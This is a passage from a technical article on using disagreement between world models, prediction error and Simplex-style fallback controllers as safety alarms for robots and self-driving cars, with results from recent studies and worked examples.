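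The designers set the threshold $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction, which relies only on the ranking of past scores. For each held-out recording, they find the level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stay below. With 100 recordings and a target of 95%, they set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. If a new recording comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the threshold.

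This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not ensure that the alarm goes off in a dangerous situation. The guarantee would still hold if the designers replaced the disagreement between models with a random number.

Seo and colleagues measure disagreement about a state and action together because a world model can predict a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar action. In one example, a simulated car drives into a region that is missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. The predicted position looks normal, so checking that position alone would miss the error.

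In a test on a simulated car, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. The car's recordings contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no visits to the dangerous region. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised to 43%, so the result depended heavily on calibration.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block on the bottom one. The comparison included LatentSafe, a similar filter that does not use disagreement, and versions of UNISafe with other measures of uncertainty.

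| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with variance of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with the largest variance any network predicts, as in MOPO | 64% | 25% | 11% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe, but it overrode the robot's own policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for LatentSafe. The version that used plain variance had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

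Seo and colleagues tested a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought down the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. The world model had learned from 720 recordings, 90 of them failures, so the danger was not completely outside its training data.

These results show that a filter that uses disagreement can prevent accidents that a filter without it would allow. Seo and colleagues say the main weakness is that the ensemble can treat a situation as familiar even when the prediction is wrong. They add that an ensemble trained separately from the world model may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty.

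### Why copies agree on a wrong answer

The variance between the models' predictions depends only on their individual errors, not on any error they share. If five models shared an error of 2 metres and had individual errors of about 0.1 metres, their predictions would differ by only about 0.1 metres. Disagreement cannot detect this kind of common-mode failure, and adding more copies of the models doesn't help.

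*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes the same effect in networks that stand in for engineering simulations, when ensemble members converge on similar solutions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports it in networks that make predictions about linked points, such as traffic sensors. The ensemble members continued to agree when the data changed and errors grew. The ensemble improved the standard score for probabilistic predictions by less than 3% over a single network.

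Disagreement between latent world models is also least reliable far from the training data, where it would be most useful to a planner. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five copies of one model. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error in situations typical of a policy doing its task, but only 0.03 in situations produced by random behaviour. Disagreement combined with a separate score for the situation's familiarity ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

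In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for latent models like the one in Dreamer. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks and ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They measured disagreement at each step with an ensemble of five networks. To find the real error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions of the robot's body.

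When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks began high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in position kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift back to parts of the latent space that the model had often seen in training. The networks agreed about the next step there, even though the predicted robot no longer matched the simulated one. The rollouts also predicted too much reward, perhaps because the training data in those familiar regions came from successful behaviour.

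A planner that adds up disagreement over a long rollout could therefore prefer a plan whose predictions have drifted back to familiar states. Berger and colleagues contrast latent models with models that work directly from measurements such as joint positions, in which errors usually grow with disagreement. They suspect that a better uncertainty measure alone won't solve the problem in latent models.

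### When penalising disagreement does not reduce collisions

Even if disagreement reveals prediction errors, those errors may not occur near danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot sensed distances with 32 laser beams but could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. Each episode ended when the robot hit something or reached its goal.

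The planner compared 50 candidate sequences of ten actions and minimised

$$C = d_{\text{goal}} + \lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the predicted distance to the goal and $R$ is a measure of risk. (Wang's full formula also includes a small penalty for large actions.) The world model and planner stayed the same while Wang changed $R$ and its weight $\lambda$. Each setting ran on the same 200 starting situations.

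For an ensemble, disagreement meant the spread between the predictions of three copies of one architecture, which Wang trained from different random starts. For a single network, it meant the spread between repeated predictions with some connections randomly switched off. The other three measures were the distance to the nearest obstacle along the path, the predicted time until the robot came too close to an obstacle, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions.

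| Measure of risk | Collisions, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Network trained on collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |

Disagreement between the models correlated at only 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle, over about 50,000 visited states. The correlation was 0.04 on open floor, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that obstacles become predictable once the laser detects them, so the models agree near them. The models disagree more in open areas where data are sparse. A penalty on disagreement can therefore push the robot out of harmless open space and into narrow gaps.

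The increase from 26% to 34% is 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap. We can therefore be more certain that the penalty failed to help than that it caused harm. The difference between disagreement and the network trained on collisions is much clearer, with a p-value below 0.0001 at the largest weight.

The comparison also favours the other two signals. Distance to an obstacle almost defines the danger in this test, and the program calculated it from the obstacles' current positions. The network trained on collisions learned from about 50,000 labelled steps. Neither signal would help with a hazard that sensors can't detect and the training records don't include. Engineers should use a direct measurement when one exists, but disagreement may still be useful for dangers that nobody has learned to measure.

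Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the cost jumps, as in a collision. Penalizing disagreement works better when the whole state is visible and costs change smoothly. Wang did not test risk signals with camera images.

### Disagreement within a single model

A system with only one world model can still compare several estimates of how good a situation is. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, do this with a value function $\hat v$, which estimates total future reward. They run the world model forward for $k$ steps, add up the predicted rewards, and use the value function for everything after that:

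$$\hat v_k(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,i-1}\,\hat r_i + \gamma^{k}\, \hat v(\hat s_k).$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the model and the value function were both exact, the answer would be the same for every $k$, so if the answers differ, at least one of the model and the value function is wrong.

In five video games, the spread was low on levels the agent had trained on and higher on new ones. The spread on new levels fell as the agent trained on more levels. In a small grid world, an agent that avoided states with a large spread coped well when the environment became more random. This signal needs no extra models, and because it measures differences in reward, it ignores details that don't affect the task.

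In *ELVIS*, Du, Song and colleagues use an ensemble of value functions on one world model to decide how much weight to give distant predictions. The weight falls when the value functions disagree, but also when they predict high rewards, so it is not purely a measure of uncertainty. The researchers tested the method on control tasks and a real sand-spraying robot, but not as a safety alarm.

A model and a value function can also be consistent with each other but both wrong, especially if the value function was trained on the model's rollouts. This happened with the filter ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold when the value function differs from its training target. Cao and Bansal ran it on their simulated car with the slippery zone. The difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered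 the zone, so the threshold did not change in time and the car crashed.

### Prediction error as a warning

UNISafe also failed in the slippery zone. Its ensemble had learned only from driving at normal speed, and the members' predictions stayed so similar that their disagreement remained below the threshold until the crash. A map of disagreement across the whole area showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the normal road.

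The difference between the predicted and observed state rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal built their own filter on this error. At each step it compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted with the state $z_t$ inferred from the new camera image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

The filter then draws a ball around the next predicted state, finds the lowest safety value in the ball, and switches to the fallback policy if that value is too low.

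Adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction for changing conditions, sets the ball's radius from past errors. The designers choose the share $\alpha$ of steps on which they accept an error larger than the radius, and the program updates a working value $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$ in their robot-arm experiments, so each excess lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step within the radius raises it by 0.01. The next radius is roughly the level that a share $1 - \alpha_t$ of past errors stayed below. A run of large errors therefore widens the ball quickly. To avoid needless caution, they also take an upper limit on the radius from separate recordings.

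A proven bound limits how often the error can exceed the radius, but the bound is loose. With the settings from the simulated robot arm and a run of 170 steps, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 40% of steps. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the separate recordings. Even when the radius covers the error, the fallback policy may not be able to avoid harm.

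Cao and Bansal tested their new filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The arm's world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of them failures. When the model had only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared and a similar success rate. They then made the model less accurate by changing its time step or delaying its observations. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

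UNISafe achieved this low failure rate partly because the arm often stalled before finishing. The ensemble's disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over. The same method had raised no alarm for the slippery car. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's more varied movements and contacts made the ensemble more likely to disagree. Their own filter also left more attempts unfinished after these changes, because the arm's ordinary policy had not learned to continue after an interruption.

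They then made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to try to throw a tomato into a bin. For each combination of four filters and three conditions, they replayed 20 throws that had missed and 20 that had succeeded.

- In familiar conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number of the failures.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many, because the sudden movement was unfamiliar to the ensemble and also produced large errors.
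- When the observations were ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The old images looked normal, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low.

The arm followed recorded actions in these runs, so the runs could not show whether UNISafe would stall. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds the robot had available. The others took 17 or 18.

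Prediction error is better evidence that a model is wrong than disagreement between models, because it compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. But it is available only after something unexpected has happened. That is early enough if the car slides a little before it reaches the obstacle. It is too late on a bridge where the first sign of ice is a skid. S and D disagree before the car reaches that bridge. A system can use both signals, since they fail for different reasons.

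### Four possible cases

The experiments are easier to compare after separating whether the models agree from whether their disagreement affects the decision.

| Case | Example on the bridge | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree and the action is safe | S and D in July | Ordinary steps below UNISafe's threshold |
| The models agree and are wrong | Two models without an ice rule on a freezing night | The car in the slippery zone |
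| The disagreement matters to the decision | S and D on a freezing night, with a skid cost of 1,000 | The jerked tomato |
| The disagreement does not matter | S and D on the same night, with a skid cost of 10 | Open floor in Wang's test |

Disagreement is low when the models are right and also when they are all wrong in the same way, so no disagreement threshold can separate the two cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as observed errors, a direct measurement of the danger, or a model with different assumptions.

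An engineer can distinguish disagreement that matters from disagreement that doesn't by calculating what a wrong choice of model would cost. Let $a_k$ be the best action according to model $k$, and $C_k(a)$ the expected cost of action $a$ under that model. The greatest loss from following one model when another is right is

$$L = \max_{j,k}\,\bigl[C_k(a_j) - C_k(a_k)\bigr].$$

If a skid on the freezing bridge costs 1,000, S leads to a fast crossing. Under D, that crossing costs 50 and a slow one costs 1, so $L$ is 49. If a skid costs 10, a fast crossing costs at most 0.5 under either model, less than the delay cost of 1. Both models then lead to a fast crossing and $L$ is zero, although they still disagree by five percentage points about the chance of a skid.

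An alarm based on $L$ would ignore most of the disagreement that has no effect on safety. Calculating $L$ requires a score for how bad each outcome is and enough computing time to find the best action under each model. When time is limited, the planner can calculate $L$ for a shortlist of actions, as long as the list includes cautious ones.

### Would a mixed set do better?

The closest direct comparison comes from predicting the movements of other vehicles on a motorway. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) compared five copies of one network with five slightly different versions, such as one with a wider encoder and another with a deeper decoder. Each network used three seconds of past motion to predict the next five seconds.

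A region drawn from the spread of the predictions should have contained the vehicle's true position 95% of the time. It did so only 25.2% of the time with identical networks and 42.4% with varied networks. The average error was also lower with varied networks, at 0.58 metres compared with 0.65.

This suggests that variety makes disagreement more informative, but the evidence is limited. The varied networks also differed in size, so Chugh and Dorn do not attribute the whole improvement to architecture. All the networks learned from the same type of data and used the same equations of motion, so they were much more alike than a braking equation and a video model. They also predicted other vehicles' movements rather than the results of a planner's actions. Even the varied set was far too confident, partly because this test left out uncertainty due to chance.

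Wang's study could have been a better test, since its four types of world model included one built around equations of motion. But Wang measured disagreement only between copies of one network or between random variations of it, not between the four types.

The argument for a mixed set therefore rests mainly on how the models work. If five copies of a network trained on crossings without skids all made the same mistake about ice, adding D to the set would probably produce a visible disagreement.

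The measure of disagreement also has to suit the set of models. If five copies predict no harm and D predicts a 5% chance, the standard deviation of the six predictions is 1.9 percentage points. With 20 copies it falls to 1.1, so adding copies makes D's warning look weaker. The gap between the highest and lowest predictions is five points in both cases. An engineer can also combine the copies' predictions into one forecast before comparing it with D's.

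Models with different structures may constantly disagree for harmless reasons. Suppose a braking equation predicts stopping distances that are usually 1.5 metres shorter than a simulator's, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A gap of 1.6 metres is then normal, but a gap of 6 metres deserves attention. An alarm should compare the gap with its usual size for those two models in similar conditions. Models that describe the world in different terms, such as metres and a latent state, can still be compared on the chance of harm if both can predict it.

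### Checking the signal against recorded harm

Disagreement between models may not predict harm in a new system. Wang proposes checking any risk signal against real outcomes before a planner uses it. The procedure below includes that check and adds safeguards for rare hazards.

1. Collect cases that ended in harm or came close to it, together with ordinary cases, and keep them all out of training. If the records contain no harm, tyre tests or measurements of wheel slip can stand in for it.

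2. Calculate the signal for each case using only what the system would have known before acting. Then find how often a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is the signal's AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Wang rejects signals below 0.65 or with a correlation below 0.3. Disagreement scored 0.60 and 0.11 in Wang's test, while the network trained on collisions had an AUC of 0.97. The number of harmful cases matters, because with only ten of them a measured AUC of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

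3. Repeat the calculation for each kind of situation. A weak positive correlation overall can hide a negative one where most accidents happen, as it did near the moving obstacles.

4. Compare the signal with simpler ones. If a thermometer predicts skids as well as the disagreement between S and D does, the car can use the thermometer. If disagreement adds information, the system can use both.

5. Set the threshold on ordinary cases, for instance by conformal prediction, then count how many of the harmful cases exceed it. If all 59 out of 59 independent cases do, the engineer can conclude at the usual 95% level that the alarm catches at least 95% of such cases. Chugh and Dorn used 685 held-out scenes to correct a fuller version of their varied ensemble, which raised its coverage from 62% to 95%. But that figure is an average over ordinary motorway driving and could hide poor coverage in rare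 situations.

6. Run the planner in simulation with the signal switched on and off, from the same starting situations. A planner that avoids disagreement will look for plans on which the models agree, including plans on which they are all wrong, so a signal that ranked recorded cases well may stop working. Start with the smallest penalty that meets the safety target. Reliably detecting a change as large as the one from 26% to 34% would take about 500 episodes per setting if the two groups were independent, and possibly fewer with matched starting situations.

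7. Continue to compare the signal with outcomes in operation. If its AUC falls, Wang recommends relying on something measured more directly, such as the distance to an obstacle.

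## Responding when the models disagree

An alarm is only useful if the car still has time to act on it. Suppose S and D recommend different speeds when the car is 60 metres from the freezing bridge and travelling at 15 metres per second. With hard braking, slowing to 5 metres per second on the dry approach takes 14.6 metres, so the car can put off braking for

$$\frac{60-14.6}{15} \approx 3.0 \text{ seconds}.$$

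Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 50 metres and leaves only 0.7 seconds to settle the disagreement. If it isn't settled by then, the car should slow down.

Most of the experiments below pair a capable controller, usually a learned one, with a simpler one and test when to switch between them. None of them used disagreement between simple and detailed models to trigger the switch, so they show how to respond to an alarm but not how well such disagreement would work as one.

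### Six possible responses

| Response | Time needed in this example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Take another observation | 0.1 to 1 second | A measurement that can tell the models apart |
| Run the detailed model | 0.1 seconds per plan | A model that represents the disputed hazard |
| Choose an action acceptable under every model | Almost none, if the planner has already scored it | Each model's predicted cost for the same actions |
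| Slow down | 1.5 seconds with hard braking, 5 with gentle | Room to brake and no danger from behind |
| Switch to a fallback | One control step, then the manoeuvre itself | A trusted controller and a state it can recover from |
| Ask a person | Several seconds or more | Someone alert who understands the situation |

The table lists the responses roughly from least to most demanding. The car can combine them, for example by braking gently while it takes another reading. Slowing down early gives it more time for the other responses, because it takes three times as long to cover each remaining metre at 5 metres per second as at 15.

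Another observation is worth taking if its result could change the action. Suppose a road sensor can detect ice, and the bridge is icy on one freezing night in ten. With a perfect sensor, the car would slow down only on icy nights, cutting its average delay cost from 1 to 0.1. But if D is right and a skid costs 1,000, crossing fast every freezing night costs 50 on average, all from the icy nights. A sensor that misses ice one time in ten would therefore add an average skid cost of 5 while saving about 0.9 in delay. The car should rely on the sensor only if it misses ice less than about 2% of the time.

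In three seconds, a simulator that takes 0.1 seconds per plan can check 30 plans. This helps only if the simulator includes ice.

The car often doesn't need to settle the disagreement. In the earlier example, the moderate speed had an expected cost of at most 1.5 under either model, so the car could choose it without knowing which model was right.

Conditions can also change while the car is deciding. Zou argues that a deployed vehicle must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its validation still hold, and work out how any change affects safe operation. If fog hides the bridge, for instance, the car should stop waiting for a camera to detect ice.

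### The Simplex architecture

If none of the less drastic responses works, the car needs a fallback and a rule for switching to it in time. The Simplex architecture provides both. Lui Sha described it in 2001 as a way of using simplicity to control complexity, and *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers, avionics and remote-controlled cars among its early uses.

1. Engineers build a simple controller that they can verify. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it does not have to do everything the capable controller does. A delivery robot's fallback may only need to steer back to the path.
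2. They calculate the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.
3. In operation, the capable controller proposes an action at every control step. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it.
4. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
5. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once, while the current state is still recoverable.
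6. The monitor returns control when the system is safely back inside the recoverable region.

A system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe as long as the predictions and the calculated region are correct, because each step either leads to another recoverable state or switches to a controller that can handle the current state.

A system that has avoided harm so far may already be unable to recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time. They also note that the design lets engineers update the capable controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, but still want some confidence in the capable controller.

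The monitor and the simple controller must run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee breaks if an operating-system fault crashes either one. The design in *S3A* puts both on a separate chip from the capable controller.

### Placing the switching boundary

For a car approaching a barrier at speed $v$, the monitor must switch no later than

$$d_{\text{switch}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

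before the barrier, where $\tau$ is the longest delay between a check and the brakes taking hold. At 15 metres per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 19 metres on dry asphalt and 118 metres on ice. A monitor that assumed dry asphalt would switch about 98 metres too late on ice.

A more general method, in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used it for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran about 1.2 million simulations of a simple path-following controller from different starting positions and angles. From the states they counted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. It could travel 0.05 metres in one control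 step, so they set the switching distance at

$$0.681 - 0.05 = 0.631 \text{ metres}.$$

The monitor also switched to the simple controller if the robot pointed too far away from the path. It then used that controller for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations.

Jäger and colleagues tested the system on a simulated square track with a fully trained neural network and with one whose training they had deliberately cut short.

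| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the limit, but the robot was then hardly faster than with the simple controller alone. On a gently curving track, the trained network with Simplex kept almost all its speed. The deviation of 0.94 metres was well above the predicted 0.681 because the simulations used to set the boundary had not included turns as sharp as those on the square track. The 1-metre limit happened to leave enough room for this error.

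In a follow-up study, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a boundary based on a model that was too simple. They calculated the recoverable region from equations of motion that ignored wheel slip and motor delays, then made the robot steer the wrong way at random moments and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. The table gives the largest deviation, again with a limit of 1 metre. The results from the matching simulation come from random paths, and the others from circular tracks.

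| Look-ahead | Simulation with the same equations | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A look-ahead of one control step was enough when the equations were exactly right, but too short to be safe on the real robot. Engineers should therefore test a switching boundary outside the model they used to calculate it. A longer look-ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, so the capable controller runs for less time.

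This robot had two simple controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovered sooner. In the simulation that matched the equations, having both simple controllers let the capable controller stray slightly further before the monitor intervened. But an extra fallback adds another switch that can go wrong. On the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, only the setup with both broke the limit, after it switched to the faster controller during a recovery.

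The same study suggests a way to place the boundary for a mixed set of models. The recoverable region depends on how sharply the path bends, so the monitor counts a state as recoverable only if the robot could recover from it for every bend it might meet during the recovery. An engineer could apply the same rule to models, counting a state as recoverable only if the fallback works under both S and D. The check can be fast, since the robot's monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst in a control period of 50 ms.

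### Driving systems with a second stack

Several companies run a separate safety system beside a learned planner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and an onboard layer that verifies them. The model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which the layer can use to check the trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It combines rules with reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

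In the 2025 description of Waymo's system, the component that generates the car's trajectories also produces signals for validating them, though Waymo calls the validation layer independent. If that component overlooked a pedestrian, the planner and the validation layer could both be wrong.

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV separates the two systems more clearly. An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a safety-certified stack with its own perception and planning runs in parallel and provides what NVIDIA calls guardrails.

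Mobileye uses three systems for decisions that have no simple majority, such as where a lane runs. A primary system produces an answer, and a guardian checks whether it is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses a fallback system's answer. If each system fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the combination fails with probability about $3\varepsilon^2$, or 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Common-mode failures would make the real figure higher.

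Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million miles. This is strong evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show how many crashes the checking layer prevented, and Waymo doesn't say how often that layer intervenes. NVIDIA says active safety features contributed to the Mercedes-Benz CLA's top safety score, but that score also covers the whole car.

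Switching the second layer on and off is a more direct test. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports such a test in simulation, where a fallback layer reduced a learned planner's collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The layer stepped in mainly when the planned path left the road or crossed another road user's predicted path.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares designs that run two or three driving systems in parallel, with faults added to some of them. Adding a third system helped keep the car moving, even though that system had its own limitations. A design that used RSS, a set of formulas for safe distances, had to brake at 8 metres per second squared and could not keep driving in any test where an object stayed in front of the car. Both studies support having a second layer, but neither tested the commercial systems above.

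### Switching between a planner and a policy

The fallback can also be a learned policy. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, built an agent called SPOWL with one learned world model. A planner uses the model to search three steps ahead, and a separate policy, trained to keep harm close to zero, chooses an action directly. The agent follows the planner's action only if

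$$\hat Q(a_{\text{plan}}) \ge \hat Q(a_{\text{policy}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q_c(a_{\text{plan}}) \le \hat Q_c(a_{\text{policy}}),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated long-term reward and $\hat Q_c$ the estimated long-term harm. If the plan promises a reward of 12 against the policy's 10, but harm of 0.3 against 0.2, the agent follows the policy.

Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL on simulated robots that had to complete tasks while avoiding hazards. They compared it with TD-MPC2, a similar planner that ignores safety, and with SafeDreamer, which also plans with a learned world model. Each cell shows the average reward per episode, followed by the average harm.

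| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Reach a goal, harder version | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Reach a goal with a four-legged robot | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 |

SPOWL removed most of the harm and still made progress on every task, whereas SafeDreamer sometimes avoided harm by making almost no progress. The planner supplied over 60% of SPOWL's actions. Latyshev and colleagues report that switching between the planner and the policy did better than using either alone.

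SPOWL's switch is weaker than a Simplex monitor because the same learned networks evaluate both actions, and nobody has verified the policy. If the networks have never learned about ice, they can rate a fast crossing as more rewarding and no more harmful. SPOWL averages the harm estimates of five networks. When Latyshev and colleagues trained the networks on the lowest estimate instead, the agent underestimated harm and committed dangerous violations. SPOWL can also cause harm early in training, before it has learned a good policy.

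### What false alarms cost

Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a hazard, and an alarm detects 95% of hazards and goes off in 1% of harmless cases. In a million decisions there are 100 hazards, of which the alarm detects 95, and 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about one in 106. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

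How much this matters depends on the response. A response that fully prevents the harm is worthwhile if the harm is more than 106 times as bad as the response. If a skid is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, it makes sense to slow down at every alarm. If stopping to wait for a remote operator is 10 times as bad as slowing down, it doesn't make sense to stop at every alarm, because a skid is only 100 times as bad as stopping.

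A second check can make more demanding responses practical. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent, 47% of the alarms that pass both checks are real, but the two checks together miss almost 10% of hazards instead of 5%. The car can slow down at the first alarm and call the operator only if the second check confirms it.

False alarms can also prevent a system from finishing its work. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a robot that gives up at the first alarm completes only 37% of harmless tasks that take 100 decisions. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 robot checked its state every 0.05 seconds, so at that rate it would get a false alarm about five seconds after each return to normal control. Each alarm would put it in fallback for 12.45 seconds, and it would spend about 71% of its time there. The 2026 version returned control as soon as the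 robot was close enough to its path, and with a learned controller its interventions on a real urban track lasted at most 1.05 seconds. At the same false-alarm rate, interventions of that length would take up about 17% of its time. UNISafe's stalling robot arm is a measured example of the same problem.

### Handing over to a person

A car that makes two decisions a second would raise about 73 alarms an hour at these rates, nearly all of them false. If a remote supervisor spent ten seconds on each, five cars would take up all the supervisor's time. People who hear mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. A supervisor who ignored half the alarms at random would reduce the detection rate from 95% to 47.5%.

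Even a correct warning can fail, because the person receiving it may be unable to respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned about the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up, and the instructor radioed three times, but the pilot could not respond. An automatic system that the Air Force had installed less than two years earlier levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the fall, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in about three seconds.

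One incident can't show how often people fail to respond, and a distracted driver is more capable than an unconscious pilot. But the driver still needs time to take over. If that takes seven seconds, the car has to alert the driver at least 120 metres before the bridge to leave room for hard braking. An alert at 60 metres would be too late, so the car should start slowing down as it alerts the driver.

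The NVIDIA safety report similarly distinguishes between levels of automation. At Level 2, where the driver supervises throughout, the system can return control to the driver after a failure. At Levels 3 and 4, it must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place. A Level 4 car therefore cannot rely on asking a person the way Cohen and Hutter's agent does.

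### When stopping is dangerous

An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so the F-16's automatic recovery leveled the wings and put the aircraft into a climb, which gave the pilot or another system more time. A pacemaker's simple controller has to keep pacing the heart, because the patient may depend on it for every heartbeat.

The same problem arises in medicine when two models of a patient disagree. Suppose model A predicts a severe infection that a drug would cure, and model B predicts a dangerous reaction to the drug. A test can show which model is right, but the infection gets worse during the wait. The expected losses below are invented to illustrate the choice.

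| Action | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait one hour for the test | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Wait four hours for the test | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under the worst-case rule, the doctor should wait for the test if it takes one hour but treat now if it takes four, even though the models still disagree. A system that counted only the harm done by the drug would recommend no treatment, the option with the worst possible outcome in the table. The doctor may also have an option that reduces both losses, such as a different drug or treating under close observation.

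The right fallback can change during a manoeuvre. Before the car reaches the freezing bridge, it can brake to a stop on dry road. Once it is on the ice, hard braking could cause a skid, and stopping would expose the car to traffic behind it. The fallback should then be to keep rolling slowly and steer gently until the car is off the bridge. The monitor therefore has to change both the fallback and the boundary for switching to it before the car drives onto the ice.

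## Testing the system and maintaining it

An extra model adds computing, upkeep and false alarms. To justify it, the team has to show that the whole system, including the planner, alarm and fallback, causes less harm than a simpler one would. The tests below suit any set of world models, but the recent evidence on updates comes from single learned models, not mixed sets.

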